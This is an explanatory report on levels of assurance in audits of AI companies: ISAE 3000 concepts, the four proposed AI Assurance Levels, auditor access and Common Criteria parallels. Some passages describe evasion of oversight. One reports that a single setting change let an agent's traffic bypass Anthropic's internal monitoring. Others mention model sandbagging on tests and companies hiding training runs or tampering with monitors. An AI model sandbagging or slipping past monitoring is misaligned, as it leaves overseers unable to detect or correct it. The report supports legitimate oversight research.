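# Levels of assurance in audits of AI companies: how access to non-public information changes what auditors can conclude

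## Audits, claims and what assurance means

In an audit of an AI company, outsiders examine how the company builds, tests, protects and runs its AI systems, then write a conclusion that other people can use. The practice is new. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that companies took part voluntarily, that assessors concentrated on technical systems (often just a model), and that most assessors had no more access than an ordinary customer. In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require large AI developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with a safety law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Earlier rules in California and New York relied on documents that developers write about themselves, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026)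 presents the Illinois act as a move from self-reporting to independent verification.

What anyone can learn from an audit depends on what the auditor saw. A small team could truthfully write "we tested this model for three weeks and found no dangerous capability" after only sending prompts to the model through an API, the programming interface that paying customers use. Brundage and colleagues give a sentence of almost this form, about help with novel cyberattacks, as an example of what a short engagement can support. A press office could easily present that result as "this company's risk is low", a broader claim that such testing does not establish.

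The second sentence covers things that prompting the model cannot test. The company may be running a stronger model internally that no customer sees. It may keep its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it without the safeguards) on a poorly protected server. Its managers may routinely waive the checks required before a release. Three weeks of prompting gives no evidence about any of this. Even for the tested model, the first sentence means only that a search did not find the capability. To conclude that the capability is absent, a reader needs some reason to think the search would have found it.

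### Claims, criteria and evidence

Brundage and colleagues count a general-purpose model or system as frontier as long as it trails the state of the art by no more than a year on a broad set of capability benchmarks. They define a frontier AI developer as a company that trains such systems from scratch or significantly extends what an existing one can do, for example by training it further or connecting it to tools. The definition excludes companies that only build products on someone else's model.

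Evaluation means measuring or characterising something, such as how often a model helps with requests for malware. Verification means checking whether a particular claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. An audit may involve both, but plenty of useful testing is not an audit. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims to give others assurance that the stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard.

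A claim is a statement by the company about its systems or practices that someone could in principle find to be false. Some claims are too vague to be worth verifying. If a company announces only that "we thought about safety before deploying this system", an auditor can quickly confirm it, but nobody learns anything useful. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to verify what the company claims and also to evaluate it against relevant standards, including ones the company did not set, such as laws and industry practice.

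Accountants have long separated these two jobs. For anything other than past financial statements, such as sustainability reports or compliance with laws, they follow *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). In what the board calls an attestation engagement, the company or another party does the measuring and the auditor checks the result, while in a direct engagement the auditor does the measuring.

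Either way, somebody needs criteria, the benchmarks used for the measurement. The board's example is customer satisfaction. One firm might count the complaints it resolved to the customer's satisfaction and another the repeat purchases within three months, and they would get different results for the same customers. The claim "This company's risk is low" has no criteria. Under ISAE 3000, criteria that are unsuitable for a thorough engagement are also unsuitable for a light one, so more evidence alone would not make the claim auditable, and someone would first have to state what counts as low.

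Evidence is the information that the auditor uses to reach the conclusion. The auditor has to consider its quantity and quality, and must weigh whatever contradicts the company's account along with whatever supports it. A representation, which is weaker, is a formal statement by the company that the auditor accepts without checking it directly, such as an executive's signed assertion that the company has no other model of comparable ability. The IAASB requires the auditor to request some representations, including written confirmation that the company has handed over all the relevant information it is aware of. The auditor then considers whether the signatory is likely to be well informed and whether the statement fits the other evidence. That is a sensible precaution, but a statement that nothing is missing is about the hardest kind to test against the documents the company did provide.

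### The risks an audit has to cover

A company's risk profile is the overall level and kinds of risk arising from everything it develops, runs and stores. Brundage and colleagues sort those risks into four categories:

- **Intentional misuse:** people using AI systems to do harm, through cyberattacks, weapons development, fraud or large-scale disinformation.
- **Unintended system behaviour:** systems acting in ways that neither developer nor user intended. Examples run from an agent that permanently deletes critical files to a loss of human control.
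- **Information security:** theft of model weights, research or customer data, and sabotage of the systems themselves.
- **Emergent social phenomena:** harms that grow out of people's dealings with AI and fit neither misuse nor malfunction, such as emotional dependence, AI-induced psychosis and the facilitation of self-harm.

The team tested the list against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public log of harms. The categories covered every incident except those that didn't involve frontier AI, such as ones with Waymo's driverless cars, and those that didn't cause very significant harm, such as invented citations in a machine-learning book. This is decent evidence that the list covers harms that became public. It is weaker evidence for information security, because the database contains only incidents that somebody noticed and reported, and the same paper argues that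 many thefts from AI companies have probably never come to light. The team also deliberately left out slower, structural changes, such as the loss of skills among people who hand their analysis to machines.

Legal coverage is less complete. According to the same paper's comparison, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover information security fully, misuse and unintended behaviour partly, and emergent social phenomena not at all. An auditor who checked a chatbot company against only those two laws could therefore issue a clean report without asking whether users had become dependent on the product.

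### Limited and reasonable assurance

Assurance is justified confidence that a stated conclusion about a company is correct. The confidence has to rest on evidence that someone else could examine. The conclusion has to be definite, because auditors cannot assign a level of confidence to a general good impression.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) uses "assurance" more loosely, to cover measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy AI systems are, which a developer may do for its own product. By that definition, Britain had more than 524 companies in the assurance market in 2024. The accountants' narrower sense is more useful for deciding how far to rely on a particular conclusion.

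Accountants recognise two levels of assurance, limited and reasonable, and define both by what the IAASB calls engagement risk, which is the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially wrong. It does not include the risk of a false alarm, where the auditor objects to information that is materially correct. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the auditor reduces engagement risk to an acceptably low level, while in a limited one the auditor accepts a higher risk, provided that the work still meaningfully increases the reader's confidence.

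Suppose a company claims that it tested every model it released last year for dangerous capabilities beforehand. For limited assurance, an auditor identifies where the claim is most likely to be wrong, perhaps in rushed releases, and considers how staff compiled the testing record. The auditor may mostly question employees and make broad comparisons, such as checking the number of releases against the number of test reports. If the numbers do not match, a sensible explanation from staff may be enough. But if the auditor has reason to believe that the claim may be materially wrong, they must keep gathering evidence until they can determine whether it is.

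Reasonable assurance requires much more. The auditor must understand the company's internal controls over the information, which in this example are the controls meant to stop an untested model from being counted as tested. The auditor must evaluate the design of those controls and confirm that they exist, using more than the word of the people responsible for them. If the conclusion relies on the controls working, the auditor must also test whether they worked. In the example, that could mean drawing a sample of releases, tracing each to its test logs and rerunning some of the tests. If new evidence contradicts the auditor's initial view of where the risks lie, the auditor must revise the plan.

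A reasonable assurance report states its conclusion positively, saying that "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects", with the law in question. A limited assurance report uses a negative form, saying that after the work described, "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest a material breach of that law. The negative form conveys very little on its own, because an auditor who did not look for breaches would also have found none. The IAASB therefore ordinarily expects a limited assurance report to describe the auditor's work in more detail than a reasonable assurance report would, and requires it to state that the assurance is substantially lower.

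Limited assurance also covers a wide range, from a little above "clearly more than inconsequential" to just below reasonable assurance, so two reports with identically worded conclusions can rest on very different amounts of work. The board assigns no percentages to either level and holds that auditors cannot ordinarily quantify the level of assurance. Even reasonable assurance is not certainty, because auditors test samples and most of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

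The statement "We tested this model for three weeks and found no dangerous capability" in effect expresses limited assurance. Brundage and colleagues borrow accounting terms for their four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest level is "limited" and the second corresponds to "reasonable". They concede that engagements at the lowest level would not qualify as audits under the standards of some other fields.

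### Assurance, scope and safety

Scope is how much a conclusion covers, and assurance is how well the evidence supports it. An auditor could be almost certain that one version of a model refused 500 particular requests on one day, but that conclusion would barely help anyone decide whether to trust the company. A broader conclusion based on the same evidence would have lower assurance. Under ISAE 3000, a single report may carry several conclusions at different levels of assurance, and when an auditor can examine only one aspect of a subject, the report may need to make clear that it does not cover the whole.

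Audits of different scope suit different questions. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) separates audits of models, of systems and of governance. It rates model-level audits as the strongest direct signal on dangerous capabilities, but also as the ones whose assurance goes out of date fastest. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for having outsiders check whether a company follows its own published safety framework. An auditor could in principle reach reasonable assurance on this claim about the company, but a reader would still want to know whether the framework itself was any good.

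An auditor's private confidence also differs from assurance. After months in a company's offices, an auditor may feel sure, perhaps correctly, that the managers are honest. ISAE 3000 still requires the auditor to remain sceptical and to keep a file that lets an experienced colleague with no connection to the job understand what the auditor did, what evidence it produced and how the main judgements followed. Brundage and colleagues are slightly inconsistent about whose confidence a level of assurance describes. In the body of their paper it is the auditor's, while in their glossary it is the confidence a sceptical third party can have, given the access, evidence and methods. The two differ when an auditor is easily convinced or depends on the company for the next contract. The glossary's definition is better because insurers and regulators have to act on the report without having taken part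 in the audit.

The level of assurance describes how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, though people most often confuse it with how safe the company is. Brundage and colleagues accept that an auditor could find with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. If auditors with full access spent a year at a company, repeatedly got past its misuse filters by several routes, and found that outsiders could have copied the model weights, they could justifiably be very confident in that finding. Accountants call this an adverse conclusion and distinguish it from a disclaimer, in which the auditor lacks the evidence to conclude anything.

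Unfavourable conclusions also often take less work to establish than favourable ones. Brundage and colleagues discuss penetration testing, where a company pays experts to break into its own systems. They point out that an easy break-in shows the defences are unlikely to withstand real attackers of similar skill, whereas a failed attempt does not show that a real attacker would fail. Similarly, one reliable way past a filter can show that the filter is not dependable, but no number of failed attempts can prove that it is.

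Readers may nonetheless start to treat a high assurance level as a mark of safety if nearly all high-assurance reports are favourable. The same paper expects auditors and companies to work together, and expects companies to get the chance to fix problems before publication, so most of its own examples are favourable.

### Materiality

No company's account of itself is perfectly accurate, so auditors need a rule for which inaccuracies matter. They call a misstatement or omission material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the people who use the information. In an IAASB example, an auditor who sets the materiality threshold at 10,000 units would not generally need to do further work on a possible error of 100. Small errors can still add up to a material one, and some errors matter for reasons other than size, such as affecting many people, breaking a law or being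 deliberate.

The threshold for what counts as an important mistake is the same for limited and reasonable assurance, because it depends on what readers need. A limited assurance audit costs less but is more likely to miss such a mistake.

Auditors of AI companies have no agreed threshold for when an error is serious enough to matter, partly because the errors have no common unit. Most financial misstatements can be measured in money, so an auditor can total them and compare the total with profits. An auditor cannot do the same with a mislabelled test run, an unrecorded internal deployment and a filter that fails in one language. Counting them does not help much, because their importance varies. If a company reports forty capability tests but ran thirty-nine, the gap hardly matters if the missing test was about phishing emails, but it could have changed a regulator's mind if the test was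 about biological weapons. Accountants face a similar problem when a firm has obeyed nine provisions of a law and broken the tenth, and they use professional judgement to decide how significant the breach was.

Judgement of that sort needs a shared idea of who the readers are and a body of past cases, and AI auditing is short of both. A hospital choosing a chatbot, an insurer setting a premium and an official deciding whether to block a release would care about different errors. The rules are also still being written. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the only generally recognised framework for AI risk management in the United States, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is voluntary. California's SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards for auditors, and Virginia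 has so far ordered a study of how to license them. Bramwell (2026) argues in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the Illinois statute requires an audit from a profession that does not exist. Until there is a common standard, each auditor has to choose a threshold, and two auditors could disagree in good faith about whether the same omission undermines the report.

### The expectations gap

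Accountants use the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and what auditors agree to do. Fraud is the classic example. Auditors promise only reasonable assurance, but many people believe a clean audit means that nobody has falsified the accounts. In its case for AI audits, the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, describes financial auditing as a system that assures the markets that the quarterly figures from Apple and IBM "are true". Even the full audit of an American company's annual accounts promises less than that, and quarterly figures normally get only a review, which gives limited assurance.

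ISAE 3000 counts intentional misstatements as misstatements and requires the auditor to ask the company whether it knows of any actual, suspected or alleged ones. But an executive who has falsified a record has a strong reason to lie in response. Work that is good at catching honest error can therefore miss deception almost entirely. Weak independence makes this worse. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, which left the firm checking work it had helped to design. Brundage and colleagues conclude from this record that an audit regime for AI has two honest options. It can explicitly exclude some risks of deception from its promises, or it can require unusually deep access, intensive testing and strong penalties for misrepresentation.

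With AI, the public may also take the audit as assurance about the product itself. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) warns of a society that wants to hear that AI services "must operate 100% correctly and be safe". Auditors can only offer assurance that the provider's internal controls are effective when technical or institutional obstacles keep them from examining the service itself. The Illinois audits could be misread in the same way. They assess whether a developer has complied with the act, which requires it, among other things, to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and keep it up to date. If a developer passed every year but its remaining risk stayed high, the press would still report that it had passed its safety audit.

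ISAE 3000 covers cases where the law dictates the wording of an auditor's report. The auditor must consider whether readers might misunderstand the prescribed conclusion and whether further explanation in the report could prevent this. If explanation could not prevent this, the auditor must turn the work down unless the law requires them to accept it.

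## The four AI Assurance Levels

Accountants have two levels of assurance. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four for AI companies: AAL-1 (limited assurance), AAL-2 (moderate), AAL-3 (high) and AAL-4 (very high). They published the scale alongside the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit co-founded by Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI. AVERI wants to help set auditing standards and leave the audits to others, such as accounting and testing firms, according to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026).

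Readers can use an audit's level to judge how far to rely on its conclusions and which mistakes the auditor could still have made. Many of those mistakes are abstraction errors, in which someone draws a wrong conclusion about the whole company from a correct finding about one part of it. Higher levels rule out more of these errors. Brundage and colleagues expect AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits to catch some honest errors but not to be very effective against fraud, while AAL-3 and AAL-4 are meant to address deliberate deception as well.

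The table below summarizes the four levels. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to a model and read its outputs. With gray-box access, the auditor can see part of the model's inner workings, and with white-box access, all of its weights and internal activity. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. Compute accounting means tracking how a company used its computing hardware. Each level includes the access provided by the levels below it.

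| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Duration** | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years for the lead auditor | Continuous |
| **Access to systems** | Black-box access to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off | Gray-box access to key systems, with all safeguards removable; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use | White-box access to all models; training data; detailed logs; compute accounting | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure; inspection of weights, training data and deployment settings |
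| **Access to the organisation** | Written representations, organisation chart, list of key staff | Safety cases, decision records, past incidents, interviews across departments | Authority to examine any system, process or decision; all relevant staff; internal messages on safety and security | Full access for several independently selected teams; short-notice inspections |
| **Methods** | Private tests for dangerous capabilities; limited attempts to break safeguards; document review | Rerunning a sample of the company's tests; extensive attacks on safeguards; comparing policy with practice | Continuous automated monitoring; review of major decisions as managers make them | Hardware checks; unannounced inspections; attacks on the verification tools themselves |
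| **Who audits** | One organisation or a small team that discloses conflicts of interest | Accredited organisations, with cooling-off periods and varied sources of income | Several accredited auditors, paid by someone other than the company and watched by an oversight body | Lead auditors and specialist subcontractors, probably with government involvement |
| **Can detect** | Capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policy; basic failures of safeguards | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
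| **Cannot detect** | Capabilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; intentional concealment | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Compromised monitoring; collusion among several parties; tampered hardware supply chains | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
| **Assumption left standing** | The company's statements are largely true | The sample is representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Nobody has a method of cheating that expert designers failed to foresee |

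### One claim at four levels

Suppose a company claims that "we have trained no undisclosed model above the agreed size", where size means the amount of computing power used in training. The claim is specific enough to audit, but it is hard to check because it concerns an absence. When a company claims to have run a particular safety test, the auditor can ask for the logs and run the test again. An auditor has no equivalent records to request for a model that doesn't exist, and a company that had trained one secretly would be unlikely to include it in the documents it gives the auditor.

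At AAL-1, the auditor spends a few weeks on one system. The company provides an API to several versions of it, shows the model's written reasoning and its scores for possible next words, and lets the auditor switch off the filters that block certain requests and answers. Brundage and colleagues call this black-box access, though it is a little more than the strict sense of that term. Their paper's sample conclusion, limited to three weeks of testing through an API, is "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks".

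None of this testing provides evidence about the undisclosed model. An honest AAL-1 report could only state: "Management has told us in writing that it has trained no other model above the agreed size. We did not verify this." The auditor might happen on a contradiction, such as a large team on the organisation chart with no known product, but would have little time to pursue it during a few weeks devoted to a different system. The audit mainly adds an executive's signature, which is some evidence for the claim if the executive could face penalties for lying.

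AAL-2 is the first of two important thresholds because auditors' conclusions now rest mainly on direct evidence they gathered themselves over several months, though they still use the company's documents to plan their work. A misleading summary of test results could easily pass into an AAL-1 report unchallenged. The AAL-2 auditor reruns a sample of the tests, which gives them a fair chance of catching a company that reported only its best results. The auditor also checks for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, and compares the statistical patterns of the audited model's outputs with those of the model customers use, to make sure the two models are the same. The paper's example of an AAL-2 conclusion is that the auditor reproduced the company's capability tests and "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". A release gate is a set of checks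 that a model must pass before launch.

To check for an undisclosed model, the AAL-2 auditor now has records of how the company allocated its computing hardware and samples of its training logs. The auditor can add up the computing time used by the disclosed models and compare it with the total. If a third of the hardware spent the spring on work that no project lead recognises, the company will have to explain it. The explanation could well be an honest omission, such as a large experimental run that a research team didn't think to report. If everything matched, the auditor could write, "We found no other run above the agreed size in the records and log samples we examined."

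Brundage and colleagues nonetheless list undisclosed training runs among what AAL-2 cannot detect. The company supplied the records, and if someone removed a run from them, the auditor cannot find it by drawing a larger sample. To conclude that there were no undisclosed runs, the auditor still depends on the company's representation that the records are complete. Direct evidence helps greatly with claims about things that happened, but much less with claims that something did not happen.

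An AAL-3 auditor no longer has to work from samples the company picks. Every company activity is in scope unless someone establishes otherwise, the lead auditor stays for years, and the auditor may examine any system or decision. Automated monitoring tracks training, deployment and computing use as they occur, so the auditor does not have to reconstruct past activity from records. Certifications degrade automatically when something material changes. At this level, the auditor can make a positive statement about the claim. In the paper's example, the auditor can continuously observe all major training runs, and "compute accounting confirms no undisclosed runs exceeding the agreed threshold".

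That sentence is only as reliable as the compute accounting. If the company secretly rented chips through another firm, and that firm kept quiet, the accounts for the known hardware would still balance. The company might also have tampered with the monitoring software. Brundage and colleagues accept both kinds of gap and concede that a very sceptical party would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

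AAL-4 crosses the second threshold. Its conclusions have to hold "even assuming highly resourced and motivated actors aggressively exploiting opportunities to cheat". An AAL-3 auditor mostly checks whether the monitoring shows a hidden run, while an AAL-4 auditor also has to work out how a clever company could have evaded the monitoring, and then try to do it. The methods therefore extend to the hardware, with teams destroying sample chips to look for tampering, and to bounties for employees who report unaccounted computing power. The auditor could then write: "No training run above the agreed size took place, and we would expect to have detected one even if the company had tried to hide it." The paper's own example, about restrictions on further training for dangerous capabilities, similarly ends "even accounting for potential evasion attempts".

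Brundage and colleagues found no established definition of "very high assurance" in the literature on auditing, so they drew on arms control, where states have to verify the promises of rivals they distrust. They have in mind uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China on basic AI safety standards. They also expect AAL-4 auditors to discover violations quickly, before they cause significant harm.

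AAL-4 calls for several teams with "no shared dependencies" because shared dependencies can make teams miss the same faults. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) studies audits of AI agents, including audits in which the auditor is another agent. If two auditors each miss a fault with probability p, and their misses have correlation ρ, the chance that both miss it is p² + ρp(1 − p). Suppose that each team would miss a hidden training run one time in five. If their misses are independent, both will miss it 4% of the time. If the correlation is 0.5, perhaps because both teams trust the same monitoring software, the figure rises to 12%. Correlation also limits the benefit of adding teams, since n equally correlated auditors are equivalent to only n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, that is never more than two, however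 many teams take part. Nobody yet knows what the correlation would be for real audit teams at an AI company.

### Forecasts and recommendations

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues also estimated when each level would be ready to use. They considered AAL-1 achievable immediately, and Kahn describes it as similar to the outside testing that companies already pay for. They expected AAL-2 between early and mid-2026, if people invested in protecting companies' intellectual property and in standardising methods. They gave "possibly early 2027" for AAL-3 and "possibly late 2027" for AAL-4, and said both dates were uncertain and depended on significant investment beginning soon. They also call AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time of writing, so expecting AAL-4 in less than two years was ambitious.

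These are forecasts about whether the methods will be ready, and a method can be ready without any company agreeing to it. That makes them hard to score. By December 2026 the evidence on AAL-2 was mixed:

- **Protecting intellectual property:** There was real progress. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an AVERI pilot, reported in August, in which a sealed-off computing environment kept both Google's model weights and the evaluators' test questions confidential. The pilot covered a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.
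- **Duration:** Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, describe two assessments by outsiders working inside companies, which lasted three weeks and six days, well short of the months that AAL-2 requires. In November, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a four-month project with six people inside OpenAI. That is long enough, but the project examines whether models undermine their own alignment or control, which is only part of what AAL-2 covers.
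- **Standard methods:** These were further behind. Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, concedes that the paper offers only a vision and that real auditing standards need much more detail. He calls AEF-1, a voluntary standard from an association of outside evaluators, an early "bronze standard" and wants a "gold standard" that auditors could act on.

The mid-2026 forecast therefore looks somewhat early, though not wildly so.

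Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The second group might include, for example, any company that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art at the time. They aren't much more specific, partly because cost matters. They guess, with very high uncertainty, that audits would cost from a few hundred thousand dollars at the lowest level to several million a year at the highest.

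Neither recommended level would catch a deliberately hidden training run. Even if all the leading companies fully met the AAL-2 goal, outsiders would still have to take their word on whether a larger model existed. This is defensible for a hospital that wants to know whether a chatbot's safeguards work. Charnock and colleagues mention that outside assessors might one day also check agreements to slow AI development. Taking companies' word is less defensible there, because those agreements would depend on claims that no larger model is being hidden.

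### What the scale bundles together

Each level specifies how much the auditor sees, how long the work takes, which methods the auditor uses and how independent the auditor is. In a well-designed audit these would probably rise together, but they don't have to. The level descriptions list typical features but give no rule for grading an audit that resembles AAL-3 in one respect and AAL-1 in another.

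An audit can have deep access but last only a short time. In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, the evaluator found that changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitoring. METR considered some of the weaknesses "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Years of testing the public product would probably not have revealed this bypass. But the work lasted only as long as a typical AAL-1 audit and covered only part of one system. Charnock and colleagues also argue that fixed-length reviews cannot give lasting assurance, because companies keep changing their internal models and tools.

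The depth of access can also be hard to judge from the outside, because investigators who work inside a company may still lack basic access. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating an incident. They could not directly access the relevant infrastructure data or query the model involved, which an AAL-1 auditor can normally do.

Conversely, a firm that tested every one of a company's public releases through an ordinary customer account for five years would match the duration of AAL-3 but learn nothing about whether the company had trained a secret model. It would still know better than almost anyone how the company's products had changed, and it might notice a weakened safeguard within days.

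Rating both of these audits AAL-2 as a compromise would be a mistake, because they support different conclusions. The short, deep one can establish a serious flaw with high confidence but provides only weak evidence that no serious flaws exist. The long, shallow one supports decent conclusions about public products but hardly any about the rest of the company.

Independence can also vary separately from access. For ten years, an auditor might have full access to a company and get most of its income from that company. Brundage and colleagues would not count this as AAL-3, which requires the auditor's income to come from elsewhere, but a reader who heard only about the access might assume that the audit was excellent.

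Assurance also depends on whether anyone could have altered the evidence, which the AAL descriptions address mainly at the top two levels. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) summarizes the problem. Ghanem and Al-Bander give evidence its own grade, from 0 for an AI agent's account of itself to 3 for records produced inside hardware that can prove which software it ran. Logs that the provider controls get a 1, even if the auditor has full access to them. Ghanem and Al-Bander also grade the auditor on who controls it and, if it is an AI, on how much technology it shares with the system it checks. The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so even a fully independent auditor cannot make up for weak evidence.

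Applying a lowest-score rule to the AALs would put both the three-week visit and the five-year series of product tests at AAL-1. Neither audit would get more credit than it deserved, but both would get the same grade even though they can reveal almost entirely different things.

Even Ghanem and Al-Bander leave coverage out of their overall grade, because a record can be authentic and still cover only part of what it appears to cover. If software computes a digital fingerprint of a file that has been cut off at a size limit, the fingerprint will pass every authenticity check but describe only the beginning of the file. They cite a survey of 3,413 public web addresses in which the operator had to exclude 82 because the readings might have been partial, and 74 of those had stopped at exactly the size limit. They therefore want each important record to state its coverage separately. This matters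 a great deal for the undisclosed model, since a tamper-proof log of one data centre gives no information about a second one.

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, grades individual safeguards and treats two of these properties, assurance and the independence of whoever produced the evidence, as "different axes". At the first of its four levels, a safeguard exists. At the second, its design has been reviewed, at the third, its effectiveness has been measured, and at the fourth, an independent party has verified its effectiveness. The two properties are still not fully separate, because a team can't reach the top level by measuring its own safeguard. Some bundling may be unavoidable, because people have good reason to discount a team's test of its own work.

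Few critics have addressed the AALs directly, and the scale seems not to have changed. In October 2026, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) still cited the four levels in their original form in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They call the scope of audits from AAL-2 upwards the most expansive in the literature they know of, but say it omits whether employees understand what they are building, which they believe nobody has proposed auditing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. An AAL-2 auditor could interview staff, confirm that an engineer had approved every change, and still not learn that the engineer could not explain what the changes did.

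Their remedy resembles a thesis defence. An independent auditor picks an important piece of work and questions the people responsible, who have to explain its design and behaviour without help from AI. If they cannot, work that depends on it stops until they can. This could be added as another AAL requirement, but it is not obvious at which level, since a company might have complete records and perfect compute accounting even if its staff do not understand their own systems.

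### The Common Criteria

Computer security has had a scale like this for decades. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, has seven Evaluation Assurance Levels. At EAL1, a laboratory runs basic tests to check that the product works as described. At EAL7, the developer must provide a formal mathematical design, and the laboratory examines proofs about it as well as testing the product. The levels measure how thoroughly the evaluators examined the product against its stated claims. Those claims are in a separate document, the security target, so a product with very limited claims can earn a high level by meeting them.

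Windows 2000 shows how buyers could misread an assurance level. It received an EAL4 certificate in 2002, based on requirements written for a well-managed group of users without hostile intentions. In 2003 the Blaster worm spread across the internet through a flaw in Windows 2000 and its successor. The certificate did not rule out such an attack, but anyone who took EAL4 as a grade for security on the open internet had misunderstood it. AAL-2 similarly assumes that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor, and readers could overlook that assumption just as easily.

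Higher EALs also require the product to withstand more capable attackers in the laboratory's tests, so the level does indicate something about security. Similarly, AAL-4 would provide some protection by making it hard for a company to run secret projects, but the company could still act recklessly in ways its auditors can see.

The American "Orange Book" of the 1980s combined security features and assurance in a single set of grades, so a product needed particular features to earn a particular level of trust. European governments separated the two in 1991, and the Common Criteria kept them apart. Brundage and colleagues similarly distinguish assurance from safety, but each of their levels combines several components of assurance, as the Common Criteria levels do. Each EAL combines requirements for design documents, testing, secure development and the search for weaknesses.

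Under the Common Criteria, a developer whose product does not fit a standard level can meet one of the levels and add a stronger requirement in one area. The certificate then describes the product as, for example, "EAL4 augmented", often shortened to EAL4+. Makers of smart cards commonly add tests against highly skilled attackers. A similar label would suit METR's visit to Anthropic reasonably well: "AAL-1, augmented with direct testing of the agent-monitoring system". However, the plus sign does not show what the developer added, and many buyers will not open the certificate to find out.

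Governments have since come to rely less on the general EAL number. Under an agreement that took effect in 2014, countries mostly stopped recognising one another's certificates above EAL2 unless the evaluation followed an agreed profile for that type of product. The American scheme also moved towards such profiles, which specify the tests that a product such as a firewall or mobile phone must pass. The profiles were meant to produce results that different laboratories could reproduce. AI auditing is younger and what it examines changes faster, so it may run into the same difficulty sooner.

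### One number or several

There is still a good case for combining the ingredients into a single level. An insurer can write "AAL-2" into a policy, a legislator can write it into a law, and an auditor can quote a price for it, all without negotiating a dozen separate terms. A single level also makes it harder for a company to advertise only the flattering details, such as that auditors had "full white-box access", and leave out that they had it for only a week. The ingredients also depend on one another to some extent, since white-box access is of little use to auditors who have no time to learn how the systems work.

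Recent work on outside assessments still mostly treats the components of an assessment separately. Charnock and colleagues divide the design of an assessment into seven choices, including its scope, duration and terms. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, sets separate conditions for independence, range of expertise, and transparency about methods, access and terms. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify a developer's safety claims one by one.

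The claim about undisclosed models strongly supports this last approach. A single AAL-2 audit could produce good evidence that the company followed its release gate but almost none that it had no undisclosed models. Both conclusions would be reported at the same level, although readers should trust the first much more. ISAE 3000 already allows one report to mix levels, so AI auditors would not have to invent the practice.

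Separate ratings also have drawbacks. Few people outside the field would read eight of them, and two companies with different profiles would be hard to rank. A company's press office would quote whichever rating looked best. An overall level based on the lowest rating would limit this selective quoting, provided the auditor also published the individual ratings and conclusions.

A single level is therefore most useful to someone ordering an audit, while the findings on each claim matter more to someone relying on the result. For the company in the example, the top line of the report might read "AAL-2 overall". Next to the claim that the company had trained no undisclosed model above the agreed size, the auditor would write: "We found no contrary evidence in the records supplied. We relied on management's written statement that those records were complete." An insurer pricing a policy on the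 company's public chatbot might accept that, but a government deciding whether a rival state's companies had stopped training larger models should not.

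## Access to a model and what each kind lets an auditor conclude

Companies have long resisted showing outsiders much of how their models work. In 2021, while lobbying over the EU's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. The debate over how much auditors need to see took its present form in January 2024, when Casper, Ezell and colleagues published *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. As far as the public knew at the time, companies had let outsiders do little more than send prompts to their most advanced models and read some summary documents.

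Casper and colleagues compared black-box testing to judging software without reading or changing its code. They wanted auditors to have white-box access and what they called outside-the-box access, which covers the developer's code, documentation, training data and internal test results.

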